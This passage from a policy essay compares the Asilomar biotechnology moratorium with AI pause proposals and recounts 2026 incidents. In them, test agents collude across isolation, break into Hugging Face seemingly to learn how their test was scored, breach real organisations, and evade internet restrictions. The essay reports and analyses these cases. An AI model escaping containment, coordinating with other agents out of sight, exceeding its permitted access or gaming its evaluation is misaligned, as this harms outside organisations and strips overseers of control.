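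The defenders reply that caution required little sacrifice and gave people time to learn. Baltimore says the organisers all concluded that "things would have been a lot worse had we not done what we did". He has a stake in that judgement, and nobody can test it. But some benefits did not depend on the danger being real. Under the new rules, scientists from other fields who had never learned to work with microorganisms were taught to handle them safely. The rules also gave the NIH a system that it could loosen quickly. Berg and Singer contrast this with environmental regulation, which sometimes arrives only after a dramatic disaster and sometimes stays strict long after the risk has proved minimal.

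The claim that the caution "bought the knowledge" needs qualifying, because the moratorium gave scientists time for a meeting and the research that followed produced the knowledge. Some of the most reassuring evidence, such as the discovery that bacteria and other organisms exchange DNA in nature, came from ordinary biology. An AI pause would follow this example if it let researchers keep studying existing models, but a pause on most AI research would stop the kind of work that reassured the biologists.

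### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Google and Meta have also reported that advanced models left their test environments and reached the internet without permission.

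In 2023, Hanson advised waiting to design controls until AI systems failed in new ways. These incidents are such failures, so by his own argument it is time to design some controls. They are also more evidence than Berg's committee had in 1974, when nobody had seen an altered bacterium escape and have any effect.

Panda and LaRoche nevertheless think the incidents have not changed the politics much. They accept that the reports caused alarm in Washington, but say the incidents are ambiguous, are remote from most people's daily lives, and have not led to large-scale harm. They argue that such events alone are unlikely to create the steady political pressure needed to build a lasting system of oversight.

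The comparison with fallout supports them. A parent in 1961 could worry about strontium in a child's teeth, but the July attack directly harmed only a technology company and its customers, and most people had no reason to think about it a week later.

Axios reported that OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August. In September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access, and OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI imposed both pauses on itself after identified failures, so they are closer to Berg dropping his own experiment than to the moratorium.

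Politicians responded mostly with demands. The Free Beacon reports that Sanders told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to "pause AI development" and threatened Senate action if they did not. The strongest official step came in June, before the Hugging Face attack, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. The government acted on a flagged vulnerability, before any disaster. But Anthropic replied that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs article. In Persuasion, supporters of a global moratorium on superintelligence see the order as a sign that Washington has begun to take powerful AI seriously, but complain that export controls fall far short of the danger they have in mind.

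The incidents show that developers can fail to contain their models during tests. The most direct remedy is better containment with outside checks, which resembles the Asilomar rules more than a cap on training. The incidents justify a cap only if containment will keep failing as models improve. That is plausible, since more capable agents should be better at finding ways out, but one summer of incidents is not enough evidence to establish it.

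Panda and LaRoche write that the world must not wait for AI's equivalent of Hiroshima. Hiroshima itself did not quickly lead to control of nuclear weapons. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms, and the first treaty to limit nuclear tests came 18 years after the bombing.

Waiting also assumes that a smaller disaster will come before an irreversible one. People who fear a sudden loss of control do not expect that warning. For them, the lesson of 1974 is to act while agreement is still easy. Berg explained Asilomar's success in a similar way. He wrote about 25 years after the conference, in remarks that the Asimov essay reprints, that the biologists had settled the issue before "entrenched, intransigent, and chronic opposition developed". The AI debate had reached that stage well before the July attack, so even after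 a clearer warning, a pause would now face opposition that the biologists never did.
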